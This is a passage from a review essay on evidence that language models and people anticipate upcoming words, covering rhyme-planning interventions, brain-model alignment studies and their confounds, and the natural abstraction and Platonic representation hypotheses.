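Jacopin's September 2026 study tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. It used publicly available cross-layer transcoders to select features that raise the scores of rhyming words. In the first experiments, the prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final rhyming word. Activating a feature had an effect only at or next to the end of the prompt, immediately before the model chose the rhyme. Random features also had their largest effects there, so effects at this position provide little evidence about planning.

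Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break after the third line, so that the model had to write the whole fourth line. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, activating a feature for "around" made that word the first in the line in 703 of 720 cases. One of these lines, "Around the beach he soon found out", keeps the poem's original rhyme with "about". The 8,640 lines from three models, some written without any intervention, showed no convincing sign that activating a feature at the line break had redirected the rhyme.

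This contrast makes the Claude result more impressive. A crude push towards "rabbit" should produce the word immediately, as happened with "around" in the small models, but Claude usually placed it at the end of a sensible line.

Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, which may have excluded features that represent a plan without immediately promoting a word. As a check, Jacopin also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break in Gemma 2 2B with one from a poem that was identical except for the word setting the rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. The result agrees with what Ma and Rui found in the smaller Gemma 3 models, and Jacopin treats it as a limit on where the Claude finding applies, not a refutation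 of it.

### What the disagreement may depend on

Size clearly matters, since larger Qwen-3 models were better at using a new rhyme and the smallest models show the weakest signs of planning. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is between 100 and 1,000 times the size of the models in that study. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B uses the line break while the larger Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 70B apparently don't.

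Training may account for some of the rest. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models further trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning because the model predicts each word of an existing text, which continues correctly even if the model failed to prepare for what came next. When a model learns from text it has written itself, a badly prepared line leaves it with no good ending. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing one model before and after such training, using the existing couplets.

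The studies also set different standards for planning. Maar and colleagues treat the ability to change the rhyme at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning, and they conclude that all the models they tested plan ahead. Ma and Rui take the same result as a sign that the model only keeps referring back to that word. Their reading of this result is more convincing, because a model that improvised the rhyme would respond in the same way. Maar and colleagues have stronger evidence in their finding that the second line itself favours the rhyme.

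Differences in intervention strength make comparisons even harder. Jacopin found that the best setting for activating a feature ranged from 1 to 25 across models and transcoders. Maar and colleagues' steering vectors differ greatly in length between models, so multiplying them all by 1.5 disturbs some models much more than others.

Claude Opus 4.6 appears to be the most capable model with a published rhyme intervention, and that study tested one couplet. Work from late 2026 has not settled whether larger models plan more reliably. Jacopin's models were small, and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (October 2026) is about events in stories, though it draws the same distinction between finding information about a later event in the hidden states and changing what the model writes. Repeating both the patching experiment and the test without the first line on the same large models would be more useful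 than another demonstration with a single poem.

### The missing experiment in people

A model writing a couplet is closer to a poet or a speaker than to the listeners and readers in most brain studies. A listener may expect "rabbit", but that expectation doesn't change the words the speaker chooses before it.

Maar and colleagues cite several studies that provide indirect evidence that speakers plan ahead. In one, people worked out sums as part of what they said, and in another, they completed lists during a conversation. Timing in such tasks can reveal planning. If a harder sum delays the start of a sentence as well as the answer within it, the speaker must have begun the calculation before speaking.

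Slips of the tongue are also evidence that people anticipate upcoming words. Someone who says "a leading list" instead of "a reading list" has put the first sound of "list" into an earlier word, so "list" must already have been active in some form. This loosely resembles backward planning because a later word affects an earlier one, but the effect is a mistake and does nothing to prepare for "list".

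Unlike a model writing one token at a time, a poet can choose the last word of a line first, write the rest of the line around it, and cross out anything that doesn't work. A finished poem may therefore show careful preparation for its rhymes without letting readers tell what the poet had in mind when first writing each line.

No available technique can replace "rabbit" with "green" in a poet's brain, or one expected word with another in a listener's. Researchers can change the first line, but then the person is responding to a different poem, as a model is when researchers alter the last word of that line. A second task or electrical stimulation of the brain can disrupt speech, but neither is precise enough to exchange one intended word for another. So although experiments can show that the representation of a later word shapes what Claude writes, nobody can run the matching experiment on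 people.

The test that Maar and colleagues used allows a partial comparison between people and models. Researchers could take couplets that people had composed aloud without time to revise, remove the first line and the last word of the second, and ask other people to complete the remaining line. They could do the same with couplets written by models. If people completed both kinds of line with the original rhyme more often than chance, humans and models would both seem to prepare for their rhymes, though the internal representations behind that preparation could still be entirely different.

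Researchers could also compare human readers with a model that is only reading. They could suppress Claude's "rabbit" features at the line break, supply the original second line, and measure how much the probability the model assigns to "rabbit" falls. For people, they could change the first line so that readers expect a different rhyme, then measure the N400 to the same final word. This would make the two tasks more similar, but researchers would be changing the expectation directly only in the model.

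## Why language models predict brain activity at all

Most comparisons between brains and language models use a model's hidden states to predict the brain activity of people reading or listening to the same text. The predictions usually beat chance, and they don't depend on activity from before a word begins. One popular explanation is that brains and models represent language alike because both learn to predict what comes next. This could be true even if pre-onset encoding turned out to reflect only stimulus dependencies. But predicting brain activity better than chance doesn't prove it, because hidden states contain much besides predictions of upcoming words.

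### Models that predict words better

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case for this explanation in *The neural architecture of language*. They compared 43 models, from GloVe to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They used fMRI recordings of people reading short passages or listening to five-minute stories, and ECoG recordings of people reading single sentences. They fitted encoding models to predict these recordings from each model's hidden states. A model's brain score is the resulting correlation divided by a ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach with such noisy data.

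GPT2-XL scored close to 100% of the ceiling for the passages and the sentences, and 32% for the stories, but the ceilings were low. For the passages, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so a perfect score corresponds to only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings. For the stories, the ceiling was 0.20, so a score of 32% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

Models that were better at predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles had higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Skill at other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same, was not related to brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded from this that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction, which helps it extract meaning efficiently. They also found that GPT2-XL scored about 51% before any training, and suggested that the transformer design itself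 might be somewhat brain-like.

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, limits the first conclusion. It found that the link between next-word prediction and brain fit fades once models surpass human language proficiency. Similarly, larger models' surprisal fits human data worse than smaller models' surprisal does.

### Features that help with many tasks

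Even a strong correlation between how well models predict words and how well they fit brain activity doesn't show that prediction causes the fit. To predict words well, a model has to represent parts of speech, topics, who "she" refers to and much else. A brain needs the same information to understand a sentence, whether or not it is predicting the next word.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested this alternative with fMRI recordings from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They compared 97 representations, including layers of GPT-2, BERT, two translation systems, and programs that label names or parts of speech. They again found a correlation (r = 0.85) between how well the next word could be predicted from a representation and how well that representation fit the brain recordings.

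They then measured how generally useful each representation was. For each representation, such as one layer of GPT-2, they trained a small network to compress the GloVe embeddings of a text into the 20 numbers that best reconstructed that representation. Next, they tested how well those 20 numbers reconstructed each of the other representations. A representation scored high if its 20 numbers usually did this better than the numbers from other representations. This score correlated with brain fit about as strongly as next-word prediction did (r = 0.86).

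The two correlations are too close to favour either explanation, and Antonello and Huth don't claim otherwise. To show that such correlations are weak evidence, they also scored each representation on how well it could reconstruct a layer of an English-to-German translation system. This score correlated with brain fit too (r = 0.78), although none of the listeners spoke fluent German and there is no reason to think their brains were translating. All of these correlations are also less reliable than they would be with 97 independent data points, because many of the representations are neighbouring layers of the same model.

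This account is consistent with the finding that other language tasks didn't matter. Judging grammar is a narrow skill, and a model can be good at it without representing much else. Next-word prediction requires so many kinds of information that it may simply be a good measure of how much a model has learned about language.

Antonello and Huth also compared how well different layers of GPT-2 predict brain activity. The fit peaked between 60% and 80% of the way through the model and then fell steeply. If the brain represents predictions of the next word, the later layers should fit at least some brain areas best, because they are better for predicting that word. In the smaller, 12-layer version of GPT-2, they fitted regressions with layer 9, with layer 12 and with both. Layer 12 explained nothing anywhere in the cortex that layer 9 didn't already explain.

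This counts against the idea that the brain represents predictions in the form that a model's last layer does, but it is weaker evidence against prediction in general. A last layer has to favour one token, whereas people may anticipate something vaguer, such as a meaning. Pal and colleagues found that GPT-J's middle layers were also the best source of information about the token after next, so a good fit in the middle layers is compatible with that kind of anticipation. Antonello and Huth accept that the brain may well predict at a more abstract level, but they object that this version of the theory is too vague to test until its supporters say what it rules out.

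*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the brain fit directly. Researchers trained models to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at language modelling. Their success shows that good next-word prediction doesn't guarantee a good brain fit. Across more than 200 language tasks, these models did worse than matched models that fitted the brain well. This is roughly what one would expect if the brain fit depends on generally useful features, though the extra training may have damaged those features in ways that had little to do with the brain.

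### Leaks between fitting and testing

The original correlation also has a more basic problem. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets used by Schrimpf's team, which had split the data into fitting and test sets at random. Suppose a passage about beekeeping has four sentences, with the second in the test set and the others in the fitting set. Brain activity changes slowly, so the scan for the second sentence will resemble the scans for the first and third. A regression can then predict it from any numbers that are similar for sentences in the same passage, even if those numbers are unrelated to how the brain processes language.

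To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of numbers that encoded only which passage a scan came from and which scans were close in time. When the researchers split the scans randomly into training and test sets, these numbers predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. They also accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one of the two passage experiments and 63% in the other. When the researchers instead kept each story entirely in one set, GPT2-XL predicted the story recordings no better than chance.

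Keeping passages together did not remove the fit for the passages, so researchers looked for simpler explanations of what was left. The random-weight version of GPT2-XL predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage already predicted. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position in the text to its token embeddings, so even an untrained model encodes position. Its hidden states also average slightly above zero, so their sum over all the tokens in a sentence grows with sentence length. Untrained models therefore provide little evidence that the transformer design is brain-like.

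Training a language model improves its predictions of brain activity, but simple features account for much of that improvement too. The table shows how much of the variation in held-out brain activity each set of features explained when the researchers kept whole passages together in splitting the data. Where an earlier feature made predictions worse, they left it out.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
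|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| Length, position and fixed word embeddings | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| Length, position, word embeddings, word senses and sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| GPT2-XL combined with the simpler features | 3.19% | 4.49% |

Analyzing each small brain region separately, Feghhi and colleagues estimate that length, position and fixed word embeddings account for 81% of the brain activity GPT2-XL explains in one experiment and 90% in the other. In the ECoG recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounts for 82% by itself.

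Unlike position and length, which are nuisance variables, word embeddings can reveal a real resemblance to the brain. If GloVe vectors predict brain activity, the brain and the vectors share some information about what words mean. But GloVe vectors ignore context and don't predict the next word of a sentence, so a fit that comes mostly from them tells us little about whether people and models process sentences in the same way.

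*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) then extended the group's analysis to many more models. The researchers kept neighbouring data together when splitting the dataset and used a standard regression that penalises large weights. How well models predicted the next word no longer correlated reliably with how well they fitted brain data, and models that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2, no longer fitted better than other kinds. The researchers also identified eight studies that had used random splits, a detail stated clearly in only one of them.

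### Which results survive

The 2025 preprint of this work had a harsher title, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, and its abstract attributed the interesting connections in the three datasets largely to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The published abstract says that *some* apparent alignment arose this way and that many studies avoid these problems.

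Samuel Nastase had asked for this kind of precision in his *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*. He calls their paper "unequivocally correct" about the errors but worries that readers will dismiss the whole field because of them. He lists studies that kept neighbouring data together, including work by Caucheteux and colleagues and by Antonello and Huth.

Nastase also points out that the three datasets are unusual. Each has only five to ten people, and two use isolated sentences or short passages instead of natural stories. The passage data contain only one scan per sentence and are unlikely to reveal the advantage of models that use long contexts well. Many fMRI studies have also controlled for word rate since 2016, so some researchers already knew about this confound.

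His most important point is that other teams have found the same correlation, between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it fits brain activity, in better data. Caucheteux and King reported it in 2022 with fMRI recordings from 100 people and MEG from 95, and Antonello and Huth found it using a story they had kept entirely out of the fitting. So the correlation is probably real, even though the 2021 paper isn't good evidence for it. That still leaves the question of what causes it.

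A larger study, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, May 2026), favours a modest answer. It used fMRI scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Hidden states, mostly from BERT models, predicted activity in much the same brain areas in all three languages. The hidden states did not consistently predict activity better than fixed word embeddings, but they explained some variation that the embeddings missed.

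Yang and colleagues also tested whether prediction could explain why some layers fit brain activity better than others. The layers with the best fit did not stand out on surprisal, as they should have if prediction were the explanation. Deeper and shallower layers also did not fit systematically different brain areas. They conclude that the fit probably reflects information about word meaning that stays stable across layers. Their method may have hidden some differences, because they averaged activity within 416 large regions and BERT learns to fill in blanks rather than to predict the next word. Even so, the results are good evidence that brain scores can be robust without reflecting a shared way of processing sentences.

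### Deeper layers and later brain activity

fMRI is too slow to show the order in which a brain processes a word. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, looked for that order in the MEG recordings of the three Sherlock Holmes listeners. They took nine evenly spaced layers from each model and used brain activity at each moment to predict the layer's hidden states. For every layer, they noted when the prediction was most accurate, typically around 400 milliseconds after the word began. They then correlated these times with the depth of the layers.

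Deeper layers matched later brain activity, with a correlation of 0.99 between depth and timing when the results were averaged over nine models. The correlation was 0.85 even for GPT2-XL, the oldest model. The pattern also appeared in two models that are not standard transformers, so it doesn't depend on one design. Untrained models didn't show it.

The match grew with model size and with context. Among eight Pythia models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 at 14 million parameters to 0.96 at 12 billion. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it rose from 0.19 with only the current word as input to 0.93 with 1,000 words. Both trends levelled off. Most of the benefit of context came from the first 50 words, and a model with 70 billion parameters did little better than the one with 3 billion.

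To test whether word predictability explains the pattern, Raugel and colleagues split the words into four groups by the probability a Llama model gave them. The correlation was 0.92 for the most expected words and 0.83 for the most surprising, and the timing of the layers did not differ significantly between the two. So the ordering doesn't require the listener or the model to have guessed the word correctly. But a brain that constantly predicts will often be wrong, so the result doesn't rule out prediction as the reason the two systems process words in a similar order.

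The correlation of 0.99 describes only nine points and only their order in time, so it doesn't show that the model and the brain are nearly identical. Any two systems that start with a word and gradually combine it with its context might produce a similar correlation. The correlation may also have a simpler cause. The deeper layers of a model like GPT-2 gradually shift from representing the current word to predicting the next one. A deep layer could therefore match later brain activity because the brain is by then responding to the next word, which the layer has partly predicted.

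This explanation would account for several other findings. Small models, untrained models and models without context predict the next word poorly, and models such as BERT don't need to predict it. All of these showed a weak pattern or none. If the explanation is correct, the pattern depends on prediction by the model but not by the brain. Researchers could test this by removing from each hidden state whatever a regression can predict from the next word's embedding, then measuring the times again. Until someone does, the result is intriguing but doesn't establish that brains and models follow the same steps.

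### Models trained on proteins

Being a large network of the right design does not seem to be enough for a model to fit brain data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) tested three models that learned to fill in blanks in protein sequences, much as BERT does in text. When predicting the fMRI responses of six people to 243 sentences, the protein models scored 0.03 or less on a scale where 1 is the ceiling. Models trained on text scored between 0.23 and 0.65.

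This result makes a purely generic explanation unlikely, because the protein model and the language models had similar designs and training tasks. It is less informative about *which* knowledge of language matters, because a model trained on proteins lacks even the meanings of individual words. We would expect the same result if fixed word embeddings accounted for most of the fit.

The sentences also come from one of the passage experiments that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed, and Parra doesn't say whether sentences from the same passage were kept together when the data were split. If they weren't, a text-trained model would have an unfair advantage, since it represents two sentences about beekeeping as similar and a protein model probably doesn't. The difference between the models would most likely remain with a stricter split, but it might shrink. When Parra removed the position information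 from the language models, their scores fell by as much as 0.4. Parra sees this as a sign that sentence structure matters, but it could also reflect the simple position effects found in the same data.

### What could replace a single score

The disputes so far have a common cause, which is that a single score can be high for many reasons. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, therefore proposes that researchers claim alignment only when a model passes four tests:

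- **Prediction:** the hidden states predict brain activity better than simple features do, and better than altered versions of the hidden states, such as ones shifted in time or computed from shuffled words.
- **Relations:** the model relates to different parts of the brain in the same pattern as the brain's own parts relate to one another.
- **Specific mechanisms:** removing one kind of information, such as surprisal, harms the predictions most where the brain should depend on it.
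- **Reliability:** the match comes close to the match between one brain recording and another.

A good result on one test cannot make up for a failure on another. Jia applied the four tests to 146 comparisons between six models and three sets of recordings, and no comparison passed any of the tests. To check that passing was possible, Jia used one brain recording in place of the model. It passed the relations test on all nine measures in one dataset but on none in the podcast recordings, so a language model's failure on the relations test in the podcast recordings means very little.

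Research on vision supports the idea behind the relations test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that the pattern of relations between visual areas is very stable from person to person, but that models with top scores for single areas often fail to reproduce it. Two models can fit one area equally well and still differ sharply on the pattern, and an ordinary score would not show that difference.

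Jia's overall result is harder to interpret. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons for the prediction test produced a positive correlation with the recordings. Other teams routinely find positive correlations in data of this kind, so the regressions may have been too weak to detect a real fit. The test also compares each model with the best of several altered versions, and when the scores are noisy, one of those versions will often score higher by chance. Most of the comparisons came from a single MEG dataset, and the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Jia presents the result as a limit on what these data can support and does not claim that models and brains are unrelated. The four tests are more useful than the overall result because they separate claims that a brain score combines.

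### Sentences that models represent alike

Another approach is to choose the sentences deliberately. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Hosseini, Casto and colleagues selected some sentences that several language models represented similarly and others that they represented differently. The models fitted brain recordings better for the sentences on which they agreed. The same held for pictures and vision models.

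Hosseini and colleagues argue that language models predict brain activity because good models and brains converge on the same representations. Their experiment is stronger evidence for this than a correlation across models, because it keeps the models the same and changes only the sentences. A model's training goal and general quality can't explain why it predicts brain responses to one set of sentences better than to another.

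But the two sets of sentences may differ in other ways. If the sentences that models agree on contain more common words or have a clearer topic, fixed word embeddings might explain both the agreement and the better fit to brain activity. Brain responses to the other sentences might also be noisier, which would lower the fit for any model. Researchers could address both problems by matching the two sets for word embeddings and for how consistently people's brains respond to them. If the difference in fit remained, models and brains would have to share something about whole sentences beyond the meanings of their words.

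## Whether the resemblance supports natural abstractions and easier interpretability

If people and language models share some representations of upcoming words, there are two main explanations. Models may have copied human concepts from human writing, or certain concepts may make the world easiest to predict, so any capable learner would find them. If the second explanation, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is true, human concepts should remain a good guide to the internal workings of models very different from today's.

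### What the hypothesis claims

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He divides it into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- **Human compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
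- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds and learning systems use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth argues that chaos makes such summaries common. When balls bounce around in a box, small uncertainties about their positions grow until only a few quantities remain predictable, such as the total energy. Any system that makes predictions about the box from a distance can use little besides these quantities.

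The claim that learning systems converge on the same concepts combines several smaller claims. Even if all systems draw on one limited stock of concepts, they might choose different ones, so that a person and a model have few in common. The concepts might also blend into one another, so that one system could track a gear's speed, another its temperature, and a third some mixture of the two. Wentworth expects natural abstractions to be nearly discrete, with clear gaps between them. His evidence is that people can learn a word's meaning from a few examples, which would be impossible if countless slightly different meanings were equally plausible.

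Experiments on word anticipation test only a small part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. They don't test whether physical systems have short summaries, and they compare only two kinds of learner: humans, and language models trained on text that humans wrote.

One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that abstractions can be useful without being unique, because many different sets of short summaries could help equally well with prediction. Another cites traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding this, and the navigators had as much difficulty with Western maps, although both groups had human brains and sailed the same ocean. Wentworth accepts that people's needs affect which abstractions they use. People on a tropical island may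 never form the concept of snow, but he thinks that anyone who does will form much the same one.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have since given the idea a mathematical form. A latent variable is something a learner uses to explain its data without observing it directly, such as the topic of a text. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions:

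- **Mediation:** given the latent variable, the parts of the data are independent of one another.
- **Redundancy:** each part of the data is enough, by itself, to determine the latent variable.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* introduces the stricter redundancy condition. An earlier version required only that a learner could recover the latent variable when any one part was missing. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both versions. Anyone can estimate it from one small region of the gas, and once the temperature is known, the exact motions in one region provide almost no information about motions in a distant one.

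The main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the data but may explain them with different latent variables. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation and Alice's is natural, then hers is a function of his, meaning that it can be worked out from his. In outline, the proof is that Alice's variable can be worked out from either part of the data, so it is information that the two parts share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must include that information.

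Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first part of the data as his latent variable, because the two parts are independent once the first is known. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if the first part determines it. Bob could also use the second part, so the second part must determine Alice's variable too.

### The topic of a text and the next noun

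For example, suppose a text is equally likely to be about food or sport, so its topic carries one bit of uncertainty. Each word in a food text has an 80% chance of being a food word and a 20% chance of being a sport word, and these chances are reversed in a sport text. The words are independent once the topic is known, so the topic satisfies mediation exactly.

Redundancy depends on how much text is available. A single word leaves an average of 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the topic, so it is a poor guide. With ten words, of which eight are food words and two are sport words, the odds in favour of food are

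4⁸ ÷ 4² = 4,096 to 1

The remaining uncertainty about the topic is 0.065 bits, averaged over all possible sets of ten words. The topic of an eleven-word text is therefore almost certain even when any one word is missing, which satisfies the earlier version of redundancy. Dividing a twenty-word text into two halves, as Wentworth and Lorell do with rolls of a die, satisfies the stricter version, because either half nearly determines the topic. By their error bound, any other variable that makes the halves independent must determine the topic to within 2 × 0.065 = 0.13 bits.

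Now let the latent variable be the noun that ends a sentence, and let the two parts of the data be the noun and the words before it. Mediation holds trivially, because someone who knows the noun has nothing left to learn about it from the earlier words. Redundancy requires the earlier words to determine the noun. If they leave three candidates with probabilities of 55%, 25% and 20%, as in Kuperberg and Jaeger's example, the average uncertainty is

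0.55 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.20 × 2.32 = 1.44 bits

The noun therefore fails the second condition. It would nearly meet that condition in a sentence where one noun had a probability of 99% and another had 1%, which leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty.

The theory thus gives more reason to expect people and models to share the gist of what is coming than to share the exact word. This is an inference from the definition, which Wentworth and Lorell do not apply to upcoming words. If the exact word fails the condition, the theory doesn't guarantee that people and models share it, but both may still represent "cake" in advance for some other reason.

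Several results fit the prediction, but they only weakly support natural abstractions, because any competent predictor would be surer of the gist than of the exact words. The evidence that readers anticipate meaning is stronger than the evidence that they anticipate a word's form, and readers seem to anticipate something animate even when no particular noun is obvious. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover a model's next paragraph from its hidden states, they usually recovered the topic but rarely the details.

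The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but language models predict astronomers' names that most readers have never heard. Even if one variable is a function of another, the function may be extremely hard to compute. For example, an encrypted sentence contains the same information as the original, but a simple probe could not read it. Wentworth agrees that the theory needs an account of how learners encode their abstractions.

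Redundancy also depends on how one divides the data. If two particles always lie on the same side of a line's midpoint, the position of either reveals which side the other is on. If one instead describes them by their average position and the distance between them, the redundancy might disappear. Wentworth thinks that physics provides a preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them. For a text, dividing it into words or passages is at least an obvious choice.

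### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Evidence that different systems converge comes mainly from comparing neural networks with one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows cast by the same world.

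Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the ten similar pictures. The score is the average share that matched. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores, up to about 0.16. That is only 1.6 matching neighbours out of ten, though chance would give about 0.1 out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement reduced by noise or poor agreement.

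"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones represented pictures more similarly to one another. It also used how often colours occur together in pictures to estimate how similar they are, and compared these estimates with language models' representations of colour words. Both the estimates and the representations roughly matched how people perceive colours. The colour comparison comes closer to testing the natural abstraction hypothesis than the other tests do, because it includes a human concept and data other than text.

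Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. A representation that works for many tasks has to satisfy more constraints, which leaves fewer possibilities. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation. And networks tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many needlessly complicated ones.

They also show how convergence would work in an idealised world. Some networks learn to represent things as similar when they occur together more often than chance:

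similarity(a, b) = log₂ [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

If cakes and candles occur together eight times as often as chance, their similarity is 3. If every event produced exactly one picture and one description, cakes and candles would occur together equally often in pictures and in text, so a network trained on either would learn the same similarity. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. For example, it is hard to imagine a picture that expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech".

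### Does the convergence depend on the measure?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two purely statistical reasons why larger networks can appear more alike. Some similarity measures give higher scores to vectors with more dimensions, even when the vectors are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the models have more layers.

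To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times. This gave a threshold that unrelated data would rarely exceed. They then calculated

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (maximum score − threshold)

and set negative results to zero. For example, if the maximum is 1 and the threshold is 0.30, an observed score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

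The trend mostly disappeared for measures of the overall arrangement of the data. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, they increasingly place the same things near each other, but not at the same distances.

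In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object that being a nearest neighbour means little in a collection of 1,024 items, because the nearest neighbours of a car may just be the only other vehicles available. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbours may be cars photographed from the same angle for a vision model, but captions about the same make of car for a language model. When they searched among 15 million items, the share of neighbours that matched between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

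Agreement between vision and language stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at one hundredth of the collection's size. In a collection of 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours for each item, which amounts to agreeing on a broad category. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds the same stability in another set of captioned photographs. On this reading, the neighbourhoods that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction are also evidence of broad categories.

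Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the disagreement between vision and language models. When Koepke and colleagues gave language models longer captions, agreement improved, but it levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Vision models agreed closely with one another on the fine detail, as did language models, so each kind represented the detail consistently, but the two kinds arranged it differently. The researchers also tested newer language models than Huh and colleagues had. Models that did better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision models, although the trend partly continued for tests closer to predicting text.

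*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) is somewhat more favourable. It finds that models share relations across the overall structure of the data as well as among close neighbours, and that larger models generally share more of these relations. But the trend weakens as the test requires closer agreement on actual distances. This matters because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the idealised argument for convergence implies that models should agree on distances, which the nearest-neighbour score does not measure.

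Some of the similarity between language models may also have nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that models with random weights looked more alike than trained ones. The paper attributes the similarity remaining after training to shared architecture and shared statistics of language. Shared architecture can't explain a resemblance between models and brains in the same way, but it makes agreement among transformers poor evidence about minds in general.

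Philosophical critics accept much of the data but reject the Platonic interpretation. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the underlying reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) more modestly suggests that models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data. That reading is enough for most interpretability purposes, but it implies that convergence depends on the data, so systems with very different experience might not converge.

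These studies support convergence on broad categories much better than on fine detail. This can fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a picture and its caption both indicate that there is a car, but the caption often leaves out its angle. The result with long captions is harder to fit, because the models arranged even well-described details differently.

### Other reasons for people and models to agree

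**Models learn from human text.** A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* observed that a system that predicts English captions has to learn the distinctions English speakers make. If people had divided foods into "crunchy" and "soft" and had no word for cake, a language model would have learned those categories. Its agreement with people would show only that it is good at learning from people. Huh and colleagues raise a related problem, that researchers often set out to build systems that think like humans and may abandon the ones that don't.

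Some human concepts appear without human text, which is better evidence for natural abstractions than any language model is. Colours have a similar arrangement in pictures and in language. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, also developed some of the concepts that human players use. This evidence is still limited, because people took the pictures and invented chess.

This objection applies to any experiment on word anticipation, because humans invented the vocabulary. Researchers might reduce the problem by studying a property such as "edible" instead of a particular word, and checking whether systems trained without text also represent it. But Parra's protein models fit brain data poorly, which suggests that the fit depends on learning from language.

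Two systems that learn the same statistics well enough will give similar probabilities even if they compute them differently, as *surprisal is Not a Theory* found with three small language models. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, larger models agreed most in the layers that process the input, but this agreement did not extend to the later processing that turns the input into an answer. The agreement was also strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

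Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is one reply, because it holds even if the two processes are completely different. If both learners make the same predictions and fully explain what the parts of the data have in common, any natural latent must be recoverable from both. But it need not be easy to recover, and neither learner has to use it as a separate concept. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the learners share information more than the claim that they represent it in the same format.

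Another reply is that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. This argument would be more persuasive if people and models had the same tasks. People have to eat, move about and get on with others, and they predict words mostly to understand someone. A language model first learns only to predict the next token.

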